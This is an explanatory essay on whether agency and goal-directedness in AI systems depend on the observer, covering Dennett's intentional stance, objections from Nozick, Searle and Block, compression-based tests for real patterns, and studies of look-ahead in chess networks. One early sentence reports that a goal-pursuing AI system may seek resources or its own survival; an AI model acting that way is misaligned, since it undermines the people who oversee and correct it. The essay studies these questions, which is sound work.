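# Observer-relative definitions of agency and goal-directedness in AI systems

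## The question: is having a goal a fact about the system alone?

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that can steer outcomes toward a goal. Its goal-directedness is the degree to which bringing about some outcome organises what it does. A number of philosophers and computer scientists hold that whether a system has goals depends partly on an observer, meaning whoever or whatever models the system, with its own knowledge, computing power and choice of variables. On this view agency is observer-relative, so the question "is this an agent?" has a definite answer only once someone fixes something about the observer or its model. This conflicts with the ordinary intuition that if a mouse is after the cheese, that seems to be a fact about the mouse alone, as its weight is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues for a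 very general version of the observer-relative view, in which any measurement of a system's agency needs prior choices that the system itself does not supply.

The question matters because much of the argument about AI risk rests on claims that a system pursues goals of its own. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a system that competently pursues a goal can behave badly in conditions its designers did not foresee, and may seek resources or its own survival along the way. Researchers now try to measure goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how stably a system holds a goal, starting at level 0 for purely reactive behaviour. The grades are meant as thresholds for managing risk. If a grade depends partly on who does the grading, two evaluators could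 report different results for the same system without either making a mistake.

### Five cases

Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabola along which a stone falls. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows that curve. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this example, and that of a thermostat, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The thermostat can be described about as briefly by a rule from inputs to outputs ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") as by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when it is described by such a rule.

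The third case is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water about as well as anything an engineer could have chosen, but nobody put it there, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The mouse example has two versions. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four it slips to the side it did not choose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. In MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on before it moves, and there is no ice.

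The last example is a neural network that picks good chess moves without searching ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search, would score each legal move. The network plays the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the Lichess server. Memorised positions cannot explain this, since virtually every new game contains many positions that never occurred in training.

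"Without searching ahead" means only that no program around the network tries out sequences of moves. The network might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the move-choosing network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search program. Using puzzles the network solves, they trained a probe, a small model that reads a network's internal activations, to predict the player's best move after the opponent's reply. The probe was 92% accurate. When the researchers altered the activations on the square where that later move would land, the probability the network gave to the correct first move fell, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network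 can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so varies considerably with the position.

A network that looks ahead may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but the final output is a different, usually quieter one. The look-ahead works normally in these positions. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances is higher after the winning move than after the move it played. An observer who sees only the moves therefore has quite different evidence about whether this network is "trying to win" from one who reads the activations.

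### Disagreement, relativity and denial

Three claims tend to run together in discussions of this subject, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that observers with different knowledge reach different verdicts. Someone who watches the icy mouse go right ten times may conclude that it simply turns right, while someone who also knows where the cheese usually lies may conclude that it is after the cheese. They could disagree in this way even if the mouse's goal were entirely a fact about the mouse. Dennett's *True Believers* describes a realist view on which having a belief is like carrying a virus, an internal matter of fact that outsiders can guess more or less reliably. Two doctors with different tests may disagree about an infection, but they cannot both be right, and better tests would settle the disagreement.

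Relativity is the stronger claim that the verdict is true or false only relative to something about the observer. Two observers could then share every fact about the mouse, disagree, and both be right, because they differ in that respect. Orseau and colleagues say that whether a system is an agent or a device is relative to the observer in roughly this sense, since the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can apply each kind of explanation. The weaker claim also involves knowledge, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. A fair test for telling them apart is whether more evidence about the system would oblige the observers to agree.

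Denial is the even stronger view that there is no truth about goals at all, whatever anyone fixes. Relativity does not imply denial. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* explains John Searle's distinction between intrinsic features, such as an object's mass, and observer-relative ones, such as being a five-dollar bill. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because of how people regard it, but a shopper who takes it for a twenty is still demonstrably wrong. The truth about the note depends on observers, but no single observer decides it. "The mouse is after the cheese" could work the same way. It might lack a truth value until someone settles, for instance, which rival goals to consider, and then have one that nobody gets to choose.

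The comparison with money is limited because people's attitudes turn the paper into money, whereas an observer who models a mouse doesn't change the mouse. The comparison shows only that a claim can be true even if its truth is relative.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) imagines a theorist who studies a physical system and asks whether it can be consistently interpreted as if it were an agent, instead of whether it is one. Several interpretations may be consistent, and the theorist wants to find all of them. Which one to use may depend on the observer, but whether an interpretation is consistent does not depend on anyone's preferences.

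### The mouse in exact terms

To say what an observer would have to fix takes a few technical terms, and the mouse is enough to introduce them.

A policy is the possibly random rule for how a system's outputs depend on what it has observed. For example, a mouse might see the cheese and go toward it with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on. That describes the mouse's policy in full without mentioning goals. The environment is the rule for how the system's actions, together with chance, produce what happens next. In the icy mouse example, two numbers describe the environment: the probability p = 0.75 that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right.

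A utility function gives each outcome a number, and so states a candidate goal. Let cheese count 1 and no cheese 0. The expected utility of a choice is then just the chance of getting the cheese:

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

Given this environment, the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese predicts that it will go right. The utility function is part of the hypothesis, so an observer can use it without assuming that anything in the mouse's brain corresponds to it.

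Real mice make mistakes, and an observer therefore needs a probability model, which assigns a probability to each thing the system might do. Log loss scores such a model. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural and the bit if it is to base 2. Here are three models of the mouse that sees the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time, with losses in nats:

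| Probability the model gives to "toward the cheese" | Loss when the mouse goes toward it | Loss when it goes away | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin flip) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

MacDermott and colleagues report the first two averages with the sign reversed, as −0.69 and −0.50. The coin flip is the baseline, and a goal gets credit only if it predicts better than that. The model in the last row has the right goal but predicts worse than the coin flip because it assumes a nearly faultless mouse. An observer's view of a system's competence can therefore matter as much as its view of the system's goal.

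Besides predicting what the mouse will do, an observer can experiment on it. A causal graph represents variables as points and direct causal influence as arrows. The icy mouse's graph is choice → position → utility. An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. If an experimenter lifts the mouse into the left square, its chance of cheese changes but the choice it has already made does not, because no arrow runs from position back to choice. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, and lets the mouse learn this, going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese will then switch to the left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will keep turning right, even though the two behaved identically before the cheese moved.

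This requires an observer who can run the experiment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists that ability among the strong assumptions under which behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, along with the assumptions that the observer sees everything relevant and that the agent maximises its utility perfectly. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

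### Relative to what?

"It depends on the observer" says little until one names what it depends on. The accounts in the literature offer at least five answers:

- The observer's computing power. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they predict human affairs particle by particle, down to the closing figure of the Dow Jones average, and never treat anyone as having beliefs. If goals are only an aid to prediction, such observers seem to have no need of ours, though Dennett argues that they would be missing something.
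- Its prior beliefs. Before seeing any behaviour, the artificial observer of Orseau and colleagues gives even odds to "agent" and "device" and spreads those odds over particular goals and particular rules. Different starting odds can produce a different verdict on the same record. One would expect this to matter most for something like the thermostat, where the two descriptions are almost equally good.
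- Its choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues have a procedure that labels variables in a causal graph as decisions or utilities, and they note that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves the mouse's utility out of the graph, the label passes to its position, and the mouse seems to be after a square instead of the cheese.
- Its set of candidate goals. In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, a shape moves about a small grid that contains four balloons, and the only goals on offer are to reach one or another of them. A shape that made straight for an empty corner would fit none of the four well. A very generous list has the opposite defect: Abel and colleagues remark that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
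- Where it draws the system's boundary. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, an example that Abel and colleagues take from the physicist Niels Bohr. The thermostat may be the box on the wall, or the box together with the designers who would have built it differently for a different heater. Kenton and colleagues reach opposite verdicts on those two systems.

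One can call the variables, candidate goals, boundary and baseline a frame. Someone must fix these choices before the question of agency has an answer. An observer can change its frame at will, but it mostly has to work with the computing power and background knowledge it has. Abel and colleagues list slightly different choices, including which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, and describe the choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal proof. Even if they are right that the system does not determine the frame, some frames may serve an observer much better than others. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's work points to one possible standard, which is how well the frame helps the observer predict and explain.

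## Dennett's intentional stance

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires when treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Some readers conclude that whether something has a mind depends on the observer, but Dennett later insisted that the patterns behind such predictions are real. His texts give some support to both readings because he stated the view rather differently in 1971, 1981 and 1991. He also wrote a handbook chapter on it, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

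### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player can choose among three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

A player taking the physical stance finds out the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits to the resulting move. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables. In practice, people take the physical stance toward a computer mostly when something obvious has gone wrong, such as when it isn't plugged in.

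From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and assumes that every part does its job. A player who has the program can work out the machine's move by following its instructions. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether they contain a spring or a battery. The method fails when a part malfunctions, and predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics.

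A player who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough for the machine to find the best move. The player then predicts the machine's move by working out which move is most rational, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the information the machine has. This requires no knowledge of circuits or code, but the prediction can fail even when every part works, because the program may play some positions badly.

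Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as the only practical one. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues similarly that the physical and design stances remain possible for language models, but that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what the models do.

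The choice of stance is practical. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when improving the program, and the physical stance when repairing the hardware. The 1971 paper therefore defines an intentional system relative to an observer, so whether something is an intentional system depends on the strategies somebody uses to make sense of what it does.

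### What a system ought to believe and want

In *True Believers*, Dennett spells the intentional stance out as a procedure. The observer:

1. decides to treat the object as a rational agent;
2. works out what such an agent ought to believe, considering its situation and what it is for;
3. works out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds;
4. predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

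This procedure depends mainly on how the observer decides what the system ought to believe and want. As a rule, the observer credits the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room usually know who else is there, but not the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers, because it doesn't interest them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool still believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the observer starts from a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes to be a good means to those ends. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate as the evidence requires.

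*Intentional Systems* applies this to a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the left hole and cheese at the right one. The observer attributes to the mouse knowledge of where both are and desires to eat and avoid danger, and predicts that it will go right. The observer makes this prediction without considering how the mouse was trained or what its brain looks like.

Dennett argues that we can expect mice to believe and want what they ought to because natural selection tends to leave behind creatures that respond appropriately to the common events in their environment. He thinks even visitors to a distant planet could take the intentional stance toward its inhabitants. Once the visitors had worked out what threatens and sustains the inhabitants, they could estimate which goals and information would serve those creatures.

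Dennett acknowledges that the procedure is circular. A mouse that runs right may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right. Or it may want to meet the cat and wrongly believe that the cat is on the right. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, as computer scientists have since proved in several forms. Only the mouse's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed constrain the interpretation.

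Observers are also reluctant to give up that assumption. If the mouse runs toward the cat, most observers will suppose that it hasn't seen the cat, or that it is unusually hungry, before they question its overall rationality. With enough such adjustments, an observer could explain away almost any failure, so the stance needs some limit on how many an observer can make.

The intentional stance often only narrows the possibilities, but this still improves prediction considerably. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. If thirty moves are legal, an observer who assigns them equal probability has a log loss of 4.9 bits whatever the machine plays. An observer who divides the probability equally among the six sensible moves has a loss of only 2.6 bits if the machine plays one of them, but an infinite loss if it plays anything else. A careful observer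 therefore leaves a little probability for blunders.

### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett's 1971 definition requires only that ascribing beliefs to a system helps predict its behaviour, not that the system really has beliefs. *True Believers* (1981) goes further, arguing that any system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. The stance works, at least a little, on clams, thermostats and apple trees. An electrician used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning "wants" the best path to the ground but will settle for the second best.

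A definition this broad needs to exclude something, and Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture hall. He excludes it because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power over it that we lacked before. A rational lectern would stay put, as this one does, if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

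The philosopher Robert Nozick saw how to turn this reasoning against people. His objection uses the Martians who can predict human affairs particle by particle:

1. People count as intentional systems, and the lectern doesn't, because in the case of people the intentional stance gives us predictions that we could not otherwise get.
2. The Martians can get all those predictions from physics, so the stance gives them nothing.
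3. From the Martians' point of view, then, people are in the same position as the lectern, and are not believers.
4. Nothing about the people changes when a Martian looks at them. Only the observer's abilities differ.
5. So whether people are believers depends on the abilities of the observer.

Dennett accepts that the Martians could predict human behaviour from physics alone, but argues that they would still gain something from the intentional stance. In his example, they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 General Motors shares. They can foresee every movement of his fingers and every sound he makes. But countless other motions, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market, and if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, nobody understands an engine without realising that different makes of spark plug will do the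 same job in the same socket.

He then has a Martian compete with an Earthling. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating every event on the route, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling's successful prediction looks like magic to the Martian, because the Earthling knows nothing of these events. An audience member at Oxford objected that a Martian who included the Earthling in its calculations would have foreseen the Earthling's prediction. Dennett agrees, but replies that the Martian would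 still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence about the car.

Dennett himself points out a flaw in this story, which is that the Martian is competing with the Earthling and so already treats at least one human as having beliefs. He concludes that any beings who observe, theorise and communicate must take the intentional stance toward themselves and one another. The Martians would therefore have the concept of belief, but this doesn't show that they would need to apply it to us. The stockbroker example is the better argument. A Martian could simulate thousands of variations on the phone call and discover that the market responds to all of them in the same way, but it would only have found the pattern more slowly, and the pattern would be just as real.

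People can actually predict a neural network's behavior the way Dennett's imaginary Martians predict ours. Anyone who has the weights of the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained can run it and get its exact next move without mentioning checkmate. If Dennett is right, someone who did only this would still miss something, for instance that a network with completely different weights would also capture an undefended queen.

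Observers are free to choose whether to use the intentional stance, and only that choice is relative to them. How well the stance would work if they used it is, in Dennett's words, "perfectly objective". *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a guide to Dennett's view for people interested in AI alignment, advises readers to stop asking whether AI systems are agents. This seems right if the question is whether agency involves something more than the stance's predictive success. But how well the stance predicts a particular system's behavior is still a factual question.

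Dennett's reply to Nozick creates a problem for his treatment of the lectern. He excluded the lectern because we already knew what it would do, which is a fact about us. If the Martians' prior knowledge doesn't disqualify people, our prior knowledge can't disqualify the lectern. He needs a test that doesn't depend on what a particular observer knows.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes such a test from information theory. He had a computer print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to make five black bars that Dennett calls "bar code". It then added a different amount of random noise to most of the pictures. About 1% of the dots are wrong in the cleanest picture and 50% in the worst, making the worst indistinguishable from pure noise.

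Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described exactly in fewer bits than it takes to list them in full. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars, sending "bar code, with the following exceptions" may take fewer. Dennett draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

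Dennett gives no bit counts, but they are easy to work out. If a fraction *f* of the dots are wrong, and the errors fall at random, the cheapest way of listing them takes on average

900 × [−*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)] bits.

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions | Saving on the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
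| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The expression in brackets is the average log loss, in bits per dot, of an observer who expects bar code and assumes the correct error rate. At 25% noise it is 0.81, compared with 1 for a coin flip. So a description compresses the data to the extent that it predicts them better than chance, which makes the compression and prediction tests equivalent for this purpose.

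The table leaves out the bits needed to describe the bars themselves, and their number depends on the language. In a language without a convenient way to say "ten black, ten white, repeat", that description could take more than the 77 bits saved at 33% noise, and the picture would then contain no pattern by this test. The observer's choice of language therefore matters in marginal cases, but it matters less as the data grow, because the observer describes the bars only once and saves a little on every dot. Martínez and a co-author derive a more formal criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data given some other information as input.

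Apart from this, the test does not mention any actual observer. Dennett says the pattern is real "whether or not anyone can concoct" the shorter description. If someone converts one of the noisier pictures into a string of letters and digits, people will see nothing in it, though creatures with other senses might. He still connects patterns to observers, but more loosely, because he thinks the idea of a pattern that nobody could recognise even in principle makes little sense.

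Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule, to connect physics to minds. The rule is the grid's entire physics, and anyone who applies it can predict the next state perfectly. Some groups of cells move across the grid intact, and in principle one could build a computer from about ten trillion cells and have it play chess against itself. Someone who guessed what it was doing could predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Observers of the grid, like Dennett's Martians, have a complete physics they can use, and the chess is still there for them to find.

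The lectern is still a problem for Dennett's test. Strictly applied, the test counts it as an intentional system, because "it wants to stay where it is, and does" describes its movements in far fewer bits than a list of its position at every moment. But "it stays where it is" is even shorter, which is a reason not to attribute desires to the lectern. Excluding the lectern requires comparing the intentional description with the best alternative, whereas Dennett's test compares it only with the full list. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison using Bayes' rule.

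### Two observers, two patterns

An observer may reasonably prefer a simple pattern with many errors to a complicated one with few. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones predicts a plain bar code pattern and expects to be wrong, say, 33% of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, but Jones replies that he would have lost all his money betting on it if it were an illusion.

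Suppose Jones and Brown each bet one dollar at even odds every time. Jones gains on average 67 − 33 = 34 cents per bet, and Brown gains 95 − 5 = 90 cents. If Brown's rule takes so long to calculate that Jones can make three bets in the same time, Jones earns $1.02 to Brown's 90 cents. If they calculate at the same speed, Brown earns much more. Which pattern is better to use therefore depends on how fast the observer can calculate and how much the observer loses by an error, but each pattern's error rate is the same for everybody.

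Description length can sometimes settle such a case. Over 900 dots, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits to list and Jones's take 823, so Brown has the shorter total description unless his rule takes some 565 bits more to state. But Dennett holds that any description shorter than the full list picks out a real pattern, and he leaves the choice among them to the observer's purposes rather than to length.

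In a more serious version of the example, Jones and Brown each interpret the same person, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree broadly but not in every detail. When their predictions differ, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is. If neither can find any order in his own failures, each will treat them as noise. Dennett argues that both interpretations could remain equally good in the long run even if they disagreed about something as momentous as whether Ella would take her own life, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true account. Just before the event, the evidence would favour whoever was right, but using it would mean switching to the design or physical stance.

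This claim is stronger than one might expect from Dennett, who calls himself a mild realist. Donald Davidson, a philosopher whose view is close to Dennett's, compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison fails because switching scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze, while Jones and Brown make different predictions about Ella.

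Even so, Ella's interpreters can't say whatever they like. An interpretation can fail more often than its rivals, or avoid failing only by adding excuses. In Dennett's example, an interpreter has to claim that someone didn't believe a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Every such excuse makes the description longer, which gives the stance the limit it seemed to lack.

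### The thermostat as the simplest case

The thermostat shows why simple systems are so easy to interpret in rival ways. Dennett is willing to credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. It would be more accurate to say that the thermostat can believe that some thing A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F it should do K. Its states are about a particular boiler only because it is connected to that boiler.

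Suppose an engineer improves the thermostat by adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the same mechanism could do fewer other jobs, and fewer interpretations fit. Eventually only one fits for practical purposes, though Dennett says that others always remain in principle. He credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with an analogy from codebreaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings that both make sense.

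Dennett concludes that no "magic moment" separates thermostats from people. Both have beliefs in the same sense, but the thermostat's are so few and so loosely tied to the world that studying it reveals very little about how a human mind is organised. He also thinks the possibility of radically different interpretations of a normal human being is negligible in practice. This is in some tension with the Ella example, although her two interpreters agree about most things.

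The observer's choices therefore matter most for simple systems, which are the ones researchers can examine most thoroughly. This is somewhat unwelcome for measuring goals in AI systems.

### Searle on what is intrinsic

Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features threatens the whole approach. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002) applies the distinction to computation. A computer's physical states count as ones and zeros only because someone treats them that way. If the choice of interpretation is free enough, the wall behind Searle is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. Searle expects that a stricter definition of computation could rule out the wall, but he thinks the deeper problem would remain, because nothing in the physics makes any state a symbol. Similarly,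 people might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but those objects would not function as chairs until somebody used or regarded them as chairs.

In Preston's summary, Searle holds by contrast that what a mental state is about is intrinsic to it. This suggests a short argument against Dennett. Having a belief is an intrinsic feature of a person, but being an intentional system, according to the 1971 definition, is relative to somebody's strategies, so having beliefs can't consist only in being an intentional system. Dennett's account also seems to lead to a regress, because the person who adopts the strategy needs beliefs too, and those would require another interpreter.

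Dennett's later view answers part of this. If a pattern is real whether or not anyone finds it, a system can be intentional without an actual interpreter, and no regress arises. The wall resembles the lectern because someone would have to know how the molecules moved before matching them to steps of the program, and would learn nothing from the match about what the molecules will do next. Millhouse (2021) turns this into a stricter criterion based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can do the interpreting. For the wall, the program would presumably have to list the matches one by one.

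This would not satisfy Searle, who accepts that there are patterns in nature to discover but denies that finding one is enough. He argues that a person doing long division consciously follows the rules, while a machine only behaves as if it did. Dennett thinks this difference is one of degree, not kind, and each argument depends on a premise that the other philosopher rejects. An evaluator who only wants to predict what an AI system will do does not need to settle the dispute, because a goal that predicts the system's behaviour is equally useful whether or not the system has it intrinsically.

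### Block's lookup table

Ned Block raises a different objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describing a machine that behaves intelligently but has no intelligence. He imagines a typed conversation that lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team writes down every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what a particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

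The machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He would accept Martians with a psychology quite different from ours as intelligent, and rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking up answers in a table.

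Block presents the example as an objection to a behaviourist definition of intelligence, but it also counts against Dennett. The intentional stance would work well on the lookup table, since an observer who treated it as Aunt Bertha would predict many of its replies. If being a believer only requires being predictable from the intentional stance, the table seems to be a believer.

One reply is that no such table could exist. Even if the judge chose among only a thousand sentences at each of thirty turns, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *True Believers* supports this reply, though it doesn't mention Block. Dennett observes that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity until it exceeds what the largest computers can handle, and he infers that anything that really behaves like a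 person must have some efficient way of representing the world. On this view, behaving like a person is evidence about how a system works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

The table is too large for anyone ever to encounter, so it doesn't undermine Dennett's test as a way of recognising believers. But the table is still a problem for his claim that passing the test is all there is to being a believer, because a definition must also be right about imaginary cases. Dennett would have to either call the table a believer or add a condition about its inner workings.

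The chess network falls somewhere between Block's lookup table and a player who understands the game. Its training on another engine's scores suggests that it merely copies that engine, but it also plays well in new positions, so nobody worked out and stored those moves in advance.

### Must beliefs be inner causes?

Many philosophers think that a belief must be something inside the believer that helps cause their behaviour. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Gall (2014) treats this view as a central version of the usual account of how we understand one another, cites Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* as a main text for it, and argues that it is mistaken. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls Fodor an "industrial-strength" realist. For Fodor, the pattern we notice in people's behaviour is real only if the brain contains a matching pattern, made of sentences in an inner "language of thought". Behaviour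 would then resemble the printed bars, produced by a perfectly regular process with some noise added.

Dennett replies that a regular pattern doesn't need a regular process behind it. He produced a second set of pictures by scattering dots around five centres, which gave blurred bars with no edges. He then had the computer pick a window of three dots at random and change them all to the majority colour, and repeat this many times. The bars ended up with fairly sharp edges, though no instruction specified edges or the width of the bars. He suspects that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way. Someone who vaguely wants lunch has to order a particular dish, and the words make the desire look more definite than it was. Evolution can also produce behaviour that follows a sensible rule even though the rule isn't written down anywhere, just as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles.

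Dennett doesn't claim that Fodor is wrong. In 1981 he expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, since nobody had come up with a plausible alternative. But he distinguishes two empirical claims, one about a pattern in behaviour and one about a matching pattern in the brain, and argues that the evidence for the pattern in behaviour is much better.

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two critics objected for opposite reasons. Fred Dretske said he was a realist about centres of gravity, since the earth pulls on every part of the moon and the resultant force acts through a point. Peter Smith said they were useful fictions. Dennett replies to both with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as precisely defined as the moon's centre of gravity, but no one has any use for it. He thinks centres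 of gravity deserve to count as real because they help describe real forces, and that beliefs do for a similar reason.

Dennett argues that a belief, understood this way, can still be a cause in the ordinary experimental sense if changing what people believe reliably changes what they do. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by read English, and changing its typeface will matter much less than changing what people take it to mean. Fodor could accept this experiment and still ask what inside each passer-by causes the behavior.

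Researchers can look inside a neural network for the causes of its behaviour. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside the chess network Leela, which is the kind of evidence for an inner cause that Fodor would want. But in the puzzles collected by Sandmann and colleagues, the intermediate layers favour the winning move and the network plays a different one. Someone who follows Dennett would presumably describe the network by whatever goal best predicts its actual moves, and count the missed wins as noise or as a preference for quiet play. A realist like Fodor could say that the network was trying to win and that something prevented it.

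## Agency relative to what an observer can predict and plan

Dennett's observer predicts what something will do next by working out what a rational agent would do, which helps only if the observer can work that out. A weak chess player who knows that a grandmaster wants to win can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but can predict fairly confidently who will win. Some writers on AI hold that something is an agent for an observer who can predict the outcome better than the actions that lead to it.

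### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any intersection, but he is confident it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and had to make different turns.

His other example is a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays about two games a year, so in any given position he would forecast the same move for either player. He says his belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore about the final position, which will probably be one of the many in which Kasparov has won.

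*Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, adds an artificial opponent. Suppose he assigns a probability to every move Kasparov might make in every position, and a computer then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. His forecasts would be the same for both opponents, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, Yudkowsky has probably missed something.

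He can hold these different expectations only because he can't work out everything that follows from his beliefs. If he could trace his forecasts through every possible game, they would imply the same probability of winning for both opponents. The passenger on the drive to the airport lacks only a map. Even if they could work out everything that follows from their beliefs, they could consistently believe that the driver's turns will suit the streets, whatever the streets are. So an observer may be unable to plan because information is missing or because there is too much to calculate.

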